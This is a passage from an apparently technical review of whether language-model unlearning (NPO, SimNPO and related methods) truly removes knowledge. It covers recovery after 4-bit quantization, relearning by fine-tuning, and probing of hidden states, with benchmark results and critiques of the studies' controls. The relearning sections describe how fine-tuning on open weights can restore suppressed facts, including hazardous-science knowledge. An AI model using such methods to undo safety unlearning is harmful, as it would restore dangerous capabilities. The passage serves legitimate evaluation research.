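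In the paper's best-known result, models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget when run at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. These figures are averages over all the methods with a retain loss, including those that use gradient ascent. The paper's example, gradient ascent with KLR on Books, goes from 13% to 89%. Each percentage is the model's VerbMem divided by the original model's at the same precision. By this calculation, the retrained model scores 36% on the News articles before rounding and 54% after it, although it was never trained on them. The average therefore overstates how much memory came back, and comparing the rounded models with the rounded retrained model is more informative.

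A smaller test used RWKU, a benchmark for making a model forget famous people it learned about in pretraining. Most of NPO's effect remained after rounding. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions was 85.9 for the original model, 46.2 after NPO and 48.9 after the NPO model was rounded. On adversarial questions, which are worded to get around the unlearning, the corresponding figures were 77.7, 31.8 and 44.0. Rounding undid more of gradient ascent's effect, raising accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank questions from 46.1 to 64.6. The test had no rounded original or retrained model as a control, so it cannot show whether the NPO model had lost the facts or only kept giving its new answers.

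### Replications in 2026

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, repeated the MUSE test while evaluating a method of their own. They included SimNPO and rounded both controls. These are their results before and after 4-bit rounding:

| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3 → 46.4 | 66.5 → 54.3 | 99.7 → 94.0 | 47.1 → 38.1 |
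| Retrained | 20.3 → 20.1 | 32.6 → 35.4 | 14.5 → 14.0 | 30.3 → 24.4 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 29.4 | 0.0 → 4.7 | 0.0 → 3.5 |
| NPO with KLR | 6.3 → 39.4 | 51.8 → 52.2 | 0.0 → 49.2 | 23.3 → 36.0 |
| SimNPO | 8.0 → 37.6 | 45.8 → 48.8 | 0.0 → 71.3 | 0.0 → 34.0 |

The models recited the text again after rounding, most strikingly with SimNPO on Books. That model had scored zero on both forgetting measures while keeping a utility of 47.8, but it recited much of Harry Potter after rounding. SimNPO makes no comparison with the original model, so the comparison in NPO's loss cannot be necessary for the text to return.

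However, the recovery was less complete than in 2024. The rounded original News model scored 46.4 on VerbMem here, compared with only 34.2 in 2024. Abitante and colleagues and Yuan and Yuan measured nearly the same score as here. A model that scores 34 or 39 therefore looks fully recovered against the 2024 control but not against the newer ones. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that NPO with KLR and SimNPO scored between 44% and 73% of the way from the rounded retrained model to the rounded original on VerbMem.

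Abitante and colleagues got a different result. On Books, rounding lowered recitation from 54.6 to 41.2 for NPO with GDR and from 51.4 to 38.7 for NPO with KLR. These models had forgotten only about half of the text before rounding, so they are a poor test of whether forgotten text returns. The News results are stronger evidence. NPO with KLR had cut recitation from 56.9 to 24.0, close to what retrained models score in the other studies. After rounding, recitation was 22.1, compared with 46.4 for the rounded original. The unlearned model could still answer many questions about the articles, with a KnowMem of 45.8 before rounding and 46.8 after, but rounding did not bring back the exact wording. So NPO with a retain loss does not always fail this test, even on the benchmark where the failure first appeared.

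*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found little recovery after NPO or SimNPO, but this doesn't show that the forgetting worked. The paper used NF4, a 4-bit format whose levels are unevenly spaced to suit the usual distribution of weights, and tested models on MUSE and on hazardous-science questions from WMDP. At standard settings, NPO, SimNPO and a related method lowered accuracy on the target questions by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, so there was almost nothing to recover. Stronger settings on Llama-3.1-8B lowered that accuracy to between 23% and 25%, about the level of guessing. But scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU also fell to between 20% and 29.5%, so the models had lost far more than the target knowledge.

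Sadhu and colleagues also found that, across the methods they compared with their own, the typical change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest NF4 interval. They conclude that such changes round to zero, which repeats the looser claim from 2024. But by the midpoint calculation, an update 47 times smaller than an interval would still change about 2% of the rounded weights, and one 828 times smaller would change about 0.1%.

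### Which weights had moved

Yuan and Yuan found a more specific cause in the training code. Many unlearning programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, and near 0.02 it is about 0.00012. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a training step typically changes a weight by 0.00001 or less. When the program adds that change to a weight of 0.02 and rounds to the nearest value it can store, it gets 0.02 again. This repeats at every step, so the weight never moves.

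A training step can change only weights close to zero, where the gaps between representable values are small enough for the update to register. At this learning rate, the cutoff is a magnitude of about 0.004. When Yuan and Yuan ran the MUSE code that Zhang, Wang and colleagues had used, ten epochs of NPO with GDR left 83% of the weights exactly the same. About 99% of the weights that changed were below the cutoff.

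Relative to a weight's size, 4-bit rounding is least precise for weights near zero. In the example where the largest weight is 0.4, everything between −0.025 and 0.025 rounds to zero. A weight that unlearning has moved from 0.001 to 0.002 becomes zero, just as it would have without unlearning. The estimate that 2% of weights cross a midpoint does not apply to these weights, because no midpoint is close enough for them to cross. Rounding can therefore erase almost the whole update and leave a model close to the rounded original.

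To test this explanation, Yuan and Yuan repeated the NPO with GDR training on News and changed only how the program stored each new weight. They replaced ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which picks the upper or lower neighbour at random, with odds that make the result correct on average. A weight of 0.02 would then move by one full gap about once in twelve steps, so small updates could accumulate. With stochastic rounding, 92% of the weights moved. Both versions scored 0.0 on recitation before 4-bit rounding. Afterwards, the model trained with ordinary rounding scored 30.2 and the one trained with stochastic rounding 0.09, averaged over three runs each. Storing the weights at 32 bits during training also prevented the return, with a score of 0.45. For comparison, the retrained model scored 20.0 and the original 46.8 when rounded to 4 bits.

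Stochastic rounding may have worked by making the unlearning stronger, since it changed the weights by about 2.5 times as much overall. Yuan and Yuan therefore also stopped training early, when the models still recited a little. After 4-bit rounding, VerbMem in these models rose from 9.1 to 34.0 with ordinary storage, from 10.8 to 12.8 with stochastic rounding, and from 12.7 to 14.8 with 32-bit storage. The weights of the early 32-bit models had changed by only 25% more than those of the ordinary ones, so the size of the change probably does not account for most of the gap.

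The size of the updates still matters, though. In single runs that kept the faulty storage, doubling the learning rate cut recitation after 4-bit rounding to 0.9, while halving it made the text return under NF4 as well, with a score of 38.4. Remedies such as SURE and low-rank adapters also rely on larger updates. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) shows in experiments with NPO on MUSE News that the choice of optimizer also affects how well forgetting survives 4-bit rounding. The loss is the same in all these comparisons, so it cannot alone determine how much text returns.

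The return also depends on the 4-bit format. Yuan and Yuan got the large return with FP4, which maps a wide band of small weights to zero or almost zero. With NF4, the same fully trained models scored only 1.4. GPTQ raised recitation from 9.1 to 19.2 in a single run when the weights in each row shared one scale, but hardly raised it when each group of 64 to 256 weights had its own scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not give the group sizes they used, which may explain why others have struggled to match their GPTQ results.

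Faulty storage does not explain every case. With very coarse integer rounding, the kind closest to the formula above, switching to stochastic rounding during training reduced the return by only 30% to 50%. Results also vary across models. On TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the forgotten answers rose from 14% to 36% after FP4 rounding with ordinary storage, but only from 2.9% to 3.6% with stochastic rounding. With Gemma 4, ordinary storage had mostly prevented the forgetting, and the probability was 47% before rounding and 55% after.

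### What the returned text shows about the weights

Simple rounding uses nothing except the weights, so it cannot supply a sentence from a news article or a Harry Potter novel. In the notation of Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, where θ now stands for the unlearned weights and Y for a fact that cannot be guessed,

I(Q(θ), Y) ≤ I(θ, Y)

Rounding cannot add information about the forgotten fact to the weights. GPTQ and AWQ also use sample text, but this is general text, such as Wikipedia articles, rather than the forget set. When a rounded NPO model recites far more than the rounded retrained model, the extra text must have been recoverable from the unlearned weights before rounding. Unlearning had therefore suppressed the text without removing it in the MUSE models trained with NPO and a retain loss in 2024, and in the NPO and SimNPO models of Di Gennaro and colleagues that behaved the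 same way.

The storage fault does not weaken that conclusion for those models, but it makes them less informative about what NPO does when the program records its updates properly. Forgotten facts are unusually easy to recover from these models because 83% of their weights are frozen.

Surviving 4-bit rounding also does not show that an update has removed anything. A change that only blocks an answer will survive as well as one that erases the fact, provided it is large enough or falls on the right weights. For example, the method that Sadhu and colleagues propose enlarges the small changes in selected layers after training to try to push each weight into a different 4-bit interval. This protects the change from rounding whether or not it removed the stored knowledge.

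The models that Yuan and Yuan trained for the full ten epochs with stochastic rounding reproduced almost none of the forgotten text after 4-bit rounding, but their PrivLeak score was about +110, where a score near zero would match the retrained model. Their predictions made the forgotten articles look less familiar than articles they had never seen. An outsider could therefore still pick out the forget set almost perfectly, because the weights held information about which articles the models had been trained to forget.

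## How quickly does further fine-tuning bring the facts back?

Fine-tuning is a more powerful test than rounding for hidden knowledge, but unlike rounding, it also adds new information to the model. On the MUSE news articles, 75 steps of training on text an NPO model had been trained to forget were enough to make it recite from the articles again. It is hard to tell how much of that text the model had kept and how much it had just learned.

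Ordinary users can carry out this attack. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and that some companies let customers fine-tune models through an online service.

### What the fine-tuning data supplies

Researchers call this further fine-tuning "relearning." The fine-tuning data can be the forgotten facts themselves, other facts from the same forget set, or text from outside the forget set, such as the retain set or general trivia.

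Fine-tuning tests bear directly on removal only if they withhold the answer. A model trained on the forgotten facts themselves may answer correctly because it has learned them again. But if a researcher trains it on an invented author's genre, or on unrelated quiz questions, and it then gives the author's birthplace, the answer must have come from somewhere other than that training.

Fine-tuning data can easily supply an answer by accident. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier study that fine-tuned a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then tested it on questions about the series. One of its prompts was "Harry Potter's friends are", which those books answer.

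The retrained model should go through the same fine-tuning as a control, with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. Let A(m, T) be a model m's accuracy on the test facts after fine-tuning on data T. The evidence that unlearning left something behind is then

A(unlearned, T) − A(retrained, T)

When T withholds the test facts, the second term measures how well a model can guess them from T, the question format and general knowledge. In Deeb and Roger's test with random birthdays, the second term was at most 31.2%, so if an unlearned model reached 60%, only the 29 points above that baseline would count as recovered knowledge. The retrained model's score before fine-tuning would be the wrong baseline, because practice on similar questions can improve a model's guesses.

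When the fine-tuning data T includes the test facts, the unlearned model and the retrained model will both eventually learn them, so only a difference in speed is informative. For facts from pretraining, a retrained model is usually not available for comparison, and the best substitute is a set of questions whose answers are very hard to guess.

### Tests that withhold the answer

Hu and colleagues call their attack "benign relearning" because the fine-tuning data can be harmless and need not contain the answer. In one test, they used gradient ascent to train Phi-1.5, a small language model, to forget ten TOFU authors. For each author, they chose one book, set aside every question-answer pair that mentioned it, and fine-tuned the unlearned model on some of the remaining pairs. They then checked whether the model could name the omitted book.

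One question was which of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's books is as famous as "Promise by the Seine". The original model answered "Le Petit Sultan", and the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on pairs that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", the model answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. A model is very unlikely to produce that title by chance.

In a second test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels, then applied an unlearning method that trained it on alternative wordings of the original text. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the relearned one answered "Hermione Granger". This is weaker evidence about what the unlearning left behind, because Llama-2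 had very probably learned the name before it was fine-tuned on the novels. A control model that was never fine-tuned on them might recover the name just as easily.

In both tests, the attack recovered the missing word in more than 70% of cases when unlearning had stopped early, and in fewer cases when unlearning had run longer. On TOFU, the success rate fell when relearning ran for more than 40 steps, whatever the stage of unlearning.

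Neither test included NPO, but Hu and colleagues list it among five methods in a separate test on hazardous-science questions. The relearning text in that test was general material based on public articles.

Deeb and Roger's test is stricter because its facts are close to independent. They used four sets of questions: dates of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, hazardous-science questions with overlapping items removed, and the random birthdays. For each set, they fine-tuned an unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The independence of the facts let them train the model long and thoroughly without teaching it the test answers. With overlapping facts, a researcher would have to keep the training set small to avoid that risk.

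They also used plain statements for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for relearning and testing, so success did not depend on repeating the exact text the model had learned to avoid. For the main results, they considered only unlearning that lowered accuracy on retained questions by at most 5%, which excludes models that unlearning had broadly damaged. They gave the original model the same fine-tuning, so practice with multiple-choice questions can hardly explain the 88% recovery for pretraining facts.

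The tests did not include NPO. The closest method tested was gradient ascent with a retain term. NPO is unlikely to remove far more knowledge than this method did, but it could, because its fading weight changes which answers get the most training.

### NPO models retrained on forgotten text

Most of the relearning results for NPO come from experiments that supplied at least some of the forgotten text. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* tested MUSE News with Llama-2-7B and TOFU's 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Each unlearned model got 75 further training steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. On TOFU, the score is the percentage of answers from which the correct answer follows, according to a separate language model. The table gives scores before and after relearning:

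| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | TOFU: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no relearning | 56.3 | 63.7 | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 | 22.4 → 31.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 18.6 → 20.4 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 | 15.6 → 22.4 |

The NPO model on News was almost certainly trained with a retain loss, since it kept a utility of 41.8 and NPO alone usually scores zero on this benchmark. Two versions of NPO designed to make the forgetting last longer finished within about two points of it on both News measures.

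Relearning brought NPO's VerbMem score almost back to the original model's level, but some of that rise probably came from the fine-tuning teaching the model the text again. After relearning, the SimNPO and gradient ascent models both recited the articles better than the original model did, so the fine-tuning must have taught them some of the text. A model retrained without the articles also scores about 20 on VerbMem before any relearning, so the first half of NPO's rise only brings it to that level.

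The paper describes the relearning data as a small part of the forget set, but the scores cover the whole set, so they mix text the model had just seen with text it had not. Separate scores for the two would have been much more informative, as would the same 75 steps on a retrained model, but the paper reports neither.

On TOFU, the NPO model gained only 1.8 points from fine-tuning, or about seven more correct answers out of 400. It recovered about a fifth of what it had lost, compared with three-fifths for SimNPO, while the gradient ascent model finished above the original model. This is the most favourable result for NPO in the table, but it is weak evidence that NPO removed the facts. The fine-tuning supplied at least some of the answers, so a low score means that the model was slow to learn or state them, not that it had no access to them. NPO might cause this by making the answers so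 improbable that 75 steps are not enough to make them likely again, whether or not the facts are still stored.

In a pilot experiment for *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) used NPO on the same news articles, then fine-tuned the unlearned model on a random sample of the forget set. They found that more than 100 steps could reverse the unlearning. Their score averages recitation and question answering on the forget set, so part of the reversal may again be the model learning the material anew.

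### Is the model just quick to learn?

A model may relearn facts quickly even if unlearning removed them. An unlearned TOFU model has already been trained on thousands of question-answer pairs about invented authors. Because it has already learned the style of the answers and the kinds of details they contain, it might learn facts about any new author quickly.

Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained model addresses this objection, because the retrained model was trained on the same retained authors but not the forgotten ones. If it learns the forgotten answers as quickly as the unlearned model does, the speed is not evidence of stored knowledge. A researcher could also teach the unlearned model some newly invented authors and compare how fast it learns them with how fast it relearns the forgotten ones, so both tests start from the same weights. Neither *Do LLMs Really Forget?* nor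 the larger study of reversibility described below includes these controls for NPO.

The objection is weak when the fine-tuning data leaves out the facts being tested. A model that is quick to learn about invented authors can't produce the title "Le Petit Sultan" for that reason alone if the title isn't in the data. Slow relearning also needs a control, because some methods deliberately make a model harder to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger note that such methods can do well on a test of relearning time even if they leave the information in the model.

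### When relearning fails

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026; not the *ReLearn* team) studied when relearning can restore a model. They sorted the outcomes by whether the forgotten material came back and whether unlearning had also damaged other knowledge. Their main tests used the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B and a forget set of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code. They sent the model up to 100 unlearning requests in a row, then fine-tuned it on all the text it was supposed to have forgotten.

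The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. These are the NPO results after 100 requests, before and after relearning:

| Unlearning rate | NPO: forget set | NPO: retain set | NPO with KLR: forget set | NPO with KLR: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.3 → 81.2 | 64.1 → 65.5 | 78.8 → 83.8 | 65.5 → 65.5 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 51.0 → 82.7 | 52.3 → 65.5 | 77.6 → 83.8 | 64.3 → 65.6 |
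| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 37.8 → 57.0 | 37.9 → 45.6 | 64.3 → 60.7 | 55.9 → 54.2 |

NPO caused almost no forgetting at the lowest learning rate, or when the model received only a single request at a low rate, so there was little to recover. At the middle rate, plain NPO cut forget-set accuracy by 28 points, and relearning raised it above the original level. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's knowledge of a text. A simpler explanation is that the model had just trained on that text again, and the original model might have improved as much with the same extra training.

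For plain NPO at the middle rate, retain-set accuracy rose from 52.3% back to its original 65.5%, although the relearning data came only from the forget set. NPO had therefore suppressed some of the model's ability on other text without destroying it. This does not settle what happened to the forgotten text, but it shows that training on one body of text can restore suppressed ability on another.

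At the highest rate, forget-set accuracy stayed well below its original level even after relearning, and retain-set accuracy did not recover either. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.6% to 1.0% after plain NPO and was 0.6% after relearning. Because the model was broken in general, its failure on the forget set is weak evidence that particular facts were removed.

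The relearning itself may have done some of this damage, which would make it a poor test of what the model has kept. In a run at the same high rate with only six requests, the NPO model still solved 24.7% of the mathematics problems after unlearning but only 2.0% after relearning. With KLR and 100 requests, relearning lowered accuracy even on the text used for relearning.

Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with NPO on two other models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, forget-set accuracy rose from 70.3% to 80.1% after relearning at a moderate rate, but from 20.6% to only 43.6% at 6 × 10⁻⁵. On Qwen3-14B, it rose from 75.3% to 78.6% at the moderate rate and from 30.1% to 45.2% at 6 × 10⁻⁵.

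They also measured how far each layer's average activations had moved from the original model's, along the two directions in which the original activations vary most. They propose that a large movement predicts failed recovery. On Qwen3-14B, NPO moved the activations by 18.5 units at the moderate rate and 49.5 at the high rate, and relearning reduced these distances to 5.9 and 41.6. Distance predicts recovery less well when comparing different methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent moved the activations by 2.6 units and relearning restored accuracy to 77.2%, while NPO at the high rate moved them by 1.3 units and relearning restored much less accuracy.

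### NPO models trained on other facts

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, ran a test that withholds the answers and uses knowledge from pretraining. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to give a fixed reply such as "No idea" to questions in the forget set. This set has 100 questions on five fairly obscure historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the eruption of Krakatoa. One asks who was the first person executed in the Salem trials (Bridget Bishop). A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on all of many rewordings of the question. The original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model answered at least one rewording correctly for 76% of the questions.

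They then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 600 steps, either on 200 general-knowledge questions or on the 400 questions in the retain set. Neither set contains the forgotten answers. Their main relearning comparison leaves out plain NPO, which had lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions to 6% but harmed the model's other answers. They report one result for NPO combined with sharpness-aware minimization, a training change meant to resist relearning. Fine-tuning raised that model's accuracy on the forgotten questions from 15% to 58%.

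This is the strongest relearning evidence in these studies that an NPO-based method can leave facts in the weights. The study has no retrained control, but guessing cannot plausibly explain a rise of 43 points. Even with many attempts, a model is unlikely to guess the name of an executed woman or the exact second when a space shuttle broke apart, and it certainly could not guess the answers to more than half of the questions.

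This result is limited because it concerns a modified form of NPO and the unlearned model's general answers were poor. A judge comparing them with the original model's answers gave the unlearned model a win rate of 0.1, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. Singh and colleagues say they could not get the method to work well on this data. Some of the facts may have been missing because the model had lost the ability to answer questions properly, which the fine-tuning then restored.

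General damage does not fully explain why the facts return, however. A method based on a different divergence between output distributions kept a win rate of 0.38 after 400 unlearning steps, yet training on the general-knowledge questions still raised its accuracy from 2% to 43%. The same training raised accuracy from 1% to 48% for gradient ascent with a retain loss, but only from 1% to 3% for JensUn, so this fine-tuning does not always bring the facts back.

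A later test found that fine-tuning did not bring the facts back after NPO. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, fine-tuned an NPO model on the retain set and measured its knowledge of the forget set in three ways. The scores were 12%, 37% and 43% before fine-tuning and 14%, 34% and 39% after. Accuracy on the retained training questions rose from 71.7% to 97.7%, so the fine-tuning was clearly effective.

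That is evidence in NPO's favour, because if the model had only learned to withhold answers, and this was easy to undo, the training should have weakened the effect. But two of the three scores were already fairly high, so the forgetting was incomplete. The facts that the model no longer gave might be gone, or training on more closely related data might bring them back. Training on data from the forget set itself, as in Deeb and Roger's test, would be a harder test.

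Xu and colleagues compared different kinds of relearning data, but only for gradient ascent on Yi-6B. Unlearning had reduced the model's forget-set accuracy to zero. Relearning on a tenth of the forget set restored it to 67.3%, while the same amount of retained or unrelated text restored almost nothing. When the relearning data was as large as the whole forget set, forget-set accuracy reached 79.2% after training on forgotten text, 75.9% after retained text and 65.7% after unrelated text.

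The unrelated text cannot have supplied the abstracts, but any competent model can predict much of an abstract or a computer program. Some of the 65.7% is therefore probably due to general skill. We could estimate how much by testing a model retrained without the data to be forgotten.

The same gradient ascent model still scored close to zero after 4-bit rounding and with rephrased prompts, jailbreaks or example answers in the prompt. Fine-tuning on the forgotten text raised its score to 78.2%. A model can pass all the lighter tests only because it is too damaged to respond to them.

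### Why the results differ

Recovery depends heavily on how far the unlearning has gone. Hu and colleagues recovered fewer withheld words as unlearning continued, and Xu and colleagues found less recovery at high learning rates. But longer or stronger unlearning also tends to damage the model, and a damaged model may fail at relearning for that reason alone. Deeb and Roger avoided most of this problem by limiting the loss on retained questions. Few of the NPO experiments hold that loss fixed, so their recovery figures are hard to compare.

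Where the model learned the facts may matter even more. The modified NPO model recovered many historical facts from pretraining, while the TOFU model recovered few of its invented facts. These NPO results roughly match Deeb and Roger's contrast between pretraining facts and facts added by fine-tuning, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish the cause. The unlearned model also behaved quite differently in Peleg and colleagues' test.

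How much a single model appears to recover can depend on the score used. In the News experiment, NPO's recitation score (VerbMem) rose by 41 points, while its question-answering score (KnowMem) rose by only 9. Training on news text is direct practice for continuing a news article, which is what VerbMem measures. KnowMem also had less room to rise, because the unlearned model could still answer many of the questions. On TOFU, the entailment test is so strict that even the original model scored only 26.7, so a model that has forgotten the answers can't score much lower than one that knows them.

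Overlap between the relearning data and the test is the hardest of these differences to correct for afterwards. An author's TOFU answers may share a place, a theme or a book title, so splitting the forget set at random would put related answers on both sides. Splitting it by author would prevent most of that leakage but make recovery harder if NPO had suppressed each author separately. Hu and colleagues instead removed every question-answer pair that contained a particular book title, which kept the author in the relearning data but left the answer out.

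## Is the knowledge still readable inside the model?

Fine-tuning a model to test what it still knows changes the weights being tested. Researchers can avoid this by running the unchanged model on a question and inspecting its activations as it produces an answer. Several studies have found traces there of material that NPO was meant to remove. In most of them, though, it is hard to tell how much of this the model had kept and how much came from guessing or from the tool used to read the activations.

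### Three ways to read a hidden state

A language model turns each token into a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a feed-forward component adds information stored in its own weights. The vector at a given layer is called the hidden state. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

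A probe is a small decoder that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states while the model's weights stay fixed. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the usual probe as a linear classifier whose accuracy indicates how accessible the information is. Such probes have found information that does not appear in the model's predictions, including the correct answer when the model made up a wrong one. But a probe may have learned some of its answers from its training examples.

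The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, and shows which tokens that state already makes likely. But the output layer works on vectors in the form the last layer produces, so the lens can miss information that an earlier layer holds in another form.

In activation patching, a researcher runs two models on the same text, replaces the second model's hidden state at one layer with the first model's, and lets the second model finish its computation. If the second model still predicts the fact, the copied state probably carried information about it. But the second model may itself have supplied the fact, so this method needs a control too.

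### What the output layer can ignore

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* includes a theorem about how a fact can be present in a hidden state but absent from the output. The output layer computes the logits as

V = WR + b

where R is the last hidden state, W is the output matrix and b is a fixed vector. Let v be a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving R one unit along v adds Wv to the logits. If every entry of Wv is the same, all the logits rise equally and the probabilities do not change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. For example, if "2004" has a logit of 6 and "2005" has a logit of 4, "2004" is about 7.4 times as likely, and adding 3 to both leaves that ratio the same. A fact recorded as a position along v would have no effect on what the model writes.

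The theorem also covers directions that the output layer almost ignores. Let ε be the largest gap between any entry of Wv and the best common value. Let S be the fact, C the text so far and Z the next token. Hidden states for a given fact have an average position μ_S along v, with random variation of variance τ² around it. Then

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S) / τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

where I is mutual information and N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a bell curve. If the positions for different facts follow a bell curve with a variance of 9, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 1.15 nats of information about the fact (about 1.7 bits). The next token carries at most 0.0009 nats beyond what the text so far already gives away.

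This shows that a model could hide a fact this way, but not that NPO makes it do so. The first bound relies on different facts still shifting the hidden state by different amounts. If unlearning has erased those shifts, N(μ_S) is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

The proof also assumes that the other variation in the hidden state is noise independent of the prompt. In an ordinary model, the prompt completely determines the hidden state, so this assumption cannot hold exactly. The formulas are therefore better as an illustration than as a way to measure a real model. The simpler point about equal logits does not depend on the assumption.

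The paper concludes that current methods suppress knowledge mainly by making the output layer insensitive to it. But NPO probably leaves the output layer itself largely unchanged. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that NPO had a negligible effect on that layer. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Zou and colleagues found a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the output matrices before and after unlearning, where 1 means the same direction. They caution that even a small change might matter. If the output layer stays nearly the same, any suppression must happen in earlier layers, which might, for instance, move the fact into directions that the output layer already ignored.

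### A decoder for every layer

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* looked for hidden facts by training a separate probe for each layer of each unlearned model. Each probe is a copy of the model's output layer, trained further to produce the forgotten answers from the hidden states of the layer it probes. Training used 80% of the forget questions, with the other 20% kept for testing. It ran for up to 50 epochs and stopped early when it no longer helped. These probes can write out an answer in words, unlike a classifier that chooses between fixed options.

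They tested NPO and SimNPO on three benchmarks. For TOFU and MUSE News, they used the same models as in their relearning test. On TOFU they checked whether the probe's answer entailed the correct one, and on MUSE News they measured its overlap with the correct text. For the biology part of WMDP, they turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, asked Zephyr-7B to answer them, and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 4.

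On TOFU, probes recovered more from the hidden states of almost all the unlearned models than the models' own answers contained. On MUSE News, the NPO model recited almost nothing, but probes at several layers recovered a significant amount of the articles' wording. For questions about the articles, the probes recovered more than the models' own answers only in the last layers. On WMDP, the NPO and SimNPO models' answers contained almost no correct content, but the probes again recovered a substantial amount.

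One example comes from a news article about Elton John. The question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for John and David Furnish, and the correct answer is 2005. The NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model answered 2000, but the probe at layer 28 gave 2005 for both models.

The example is less convincing than it looks. John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005. It was widely reported, and Llama-2 very probably learned about it in pretraining, so the model could guess the year of the party even if it had never seen the article.

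### What the probes may have learned

The same doubt applies to the whole experiment, because the team did not probe a retrained model. They compared each probe with the unlearned model's own answers, which is uneven because the probe had been trained on hundreds of forgotten answers for TOFU, while the model had been trained to avoid them.

The paper does not mention keeping all of an author's questions in either the training data or the test. If the team split TOFU's 400 forgotten questions at random, the average author had 16 questions in the probe's training data and 4 in the test. A probe that had learned an author's genre and home country from the 16 could often guess part of the answers to the other 4. The probes are also large enough to memorize a lot. The output matrix of the Llama model used for TOFU has about 263 million entries, and the probe trained on only 320 questions.

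Training a probe on the last layer is in effect relearning that changes only the output layer, so it needs the same control as other relearning tests, a retrained model that gets the same training. Leaving some authors out of the probe's training would also help.

Comparing layers can partly substitute for this control. A probe that had learned all its answers from the training questions might do about as well at an early layer as at a late one. On the news questions, the probe did better than the model's own answers only in the last layers, so the hidden states there probably contributed to the result. But late layers are generally better at producing sensible text, and this would also be true of a retrained model.

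The test sets were small too. Of the 100 news questions, 20 were left for testing, so a single answer can move the average by five points. On TOFU, each of the 80 test questions counts for 1.25 points, and the original and NPO models' own answers scored only about 8 points apart across the full set.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, included a retrained model, but they trained their probes to predict whether a TOFU question belonged to the forget set, not what its answer was. They trained one linear probe on the original model's last hidden layer and another on the unlearned model's, and required the two probes to agree. From this they estimated how much information about membership both models shared, which they call residual knowledge. It can be at most 1 bit because the label is yes-or-no.

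NPO left 0.23 to 0.28 bits of residual knowledge across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. SimNPO left 0.13 to 0.16 bits, and the retrained models had 0.002 to 0.003. By this measure, NPO removed some of the information but left far more than the retrained models had.

There are two reasons to treat these figures as rough. First, the information that unlearning removed and the information that stayed should add up to what the original model had, so the total should be the same for every unlearning method. But for the Llama model the totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, a gap as large as NPO's whole residual score. Second, the result for the retrained model is odd, because that model was trained on the retained authors and not the forgotten ones, so a probe should easily distinguish the two groups.

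Even if the figures are right, they do not show that the model still contains the answers. It might detect that a question is about an author it was trained to forget without retaining anything about the author's life.

### Copying hidden states between models

Activation patching can test whether the answers themselves are still in the model. Hong and colleagues used it in 2024 to study how fine-tuning makes models forget well-known concepts such as Harry Potter. In two unlearned models, they restored parts of the original model a few layers at a time. Restoring the feed-forward weights that are thought to store facts recovered almost nothing, with scores below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Restoring how strongly the last layers draw on those weights raised the score to 0.8 or more. Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning had left the stored facts intact and changed how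 the model retrieves them.

The patching experiments covered only models trained with direct preference optimization or gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss). NPO appeared only in a separate test of how unlearning affects answers. The high recovery scores also need some care to interpret, because activations copied from the original model's last layers already encode that model's answer.

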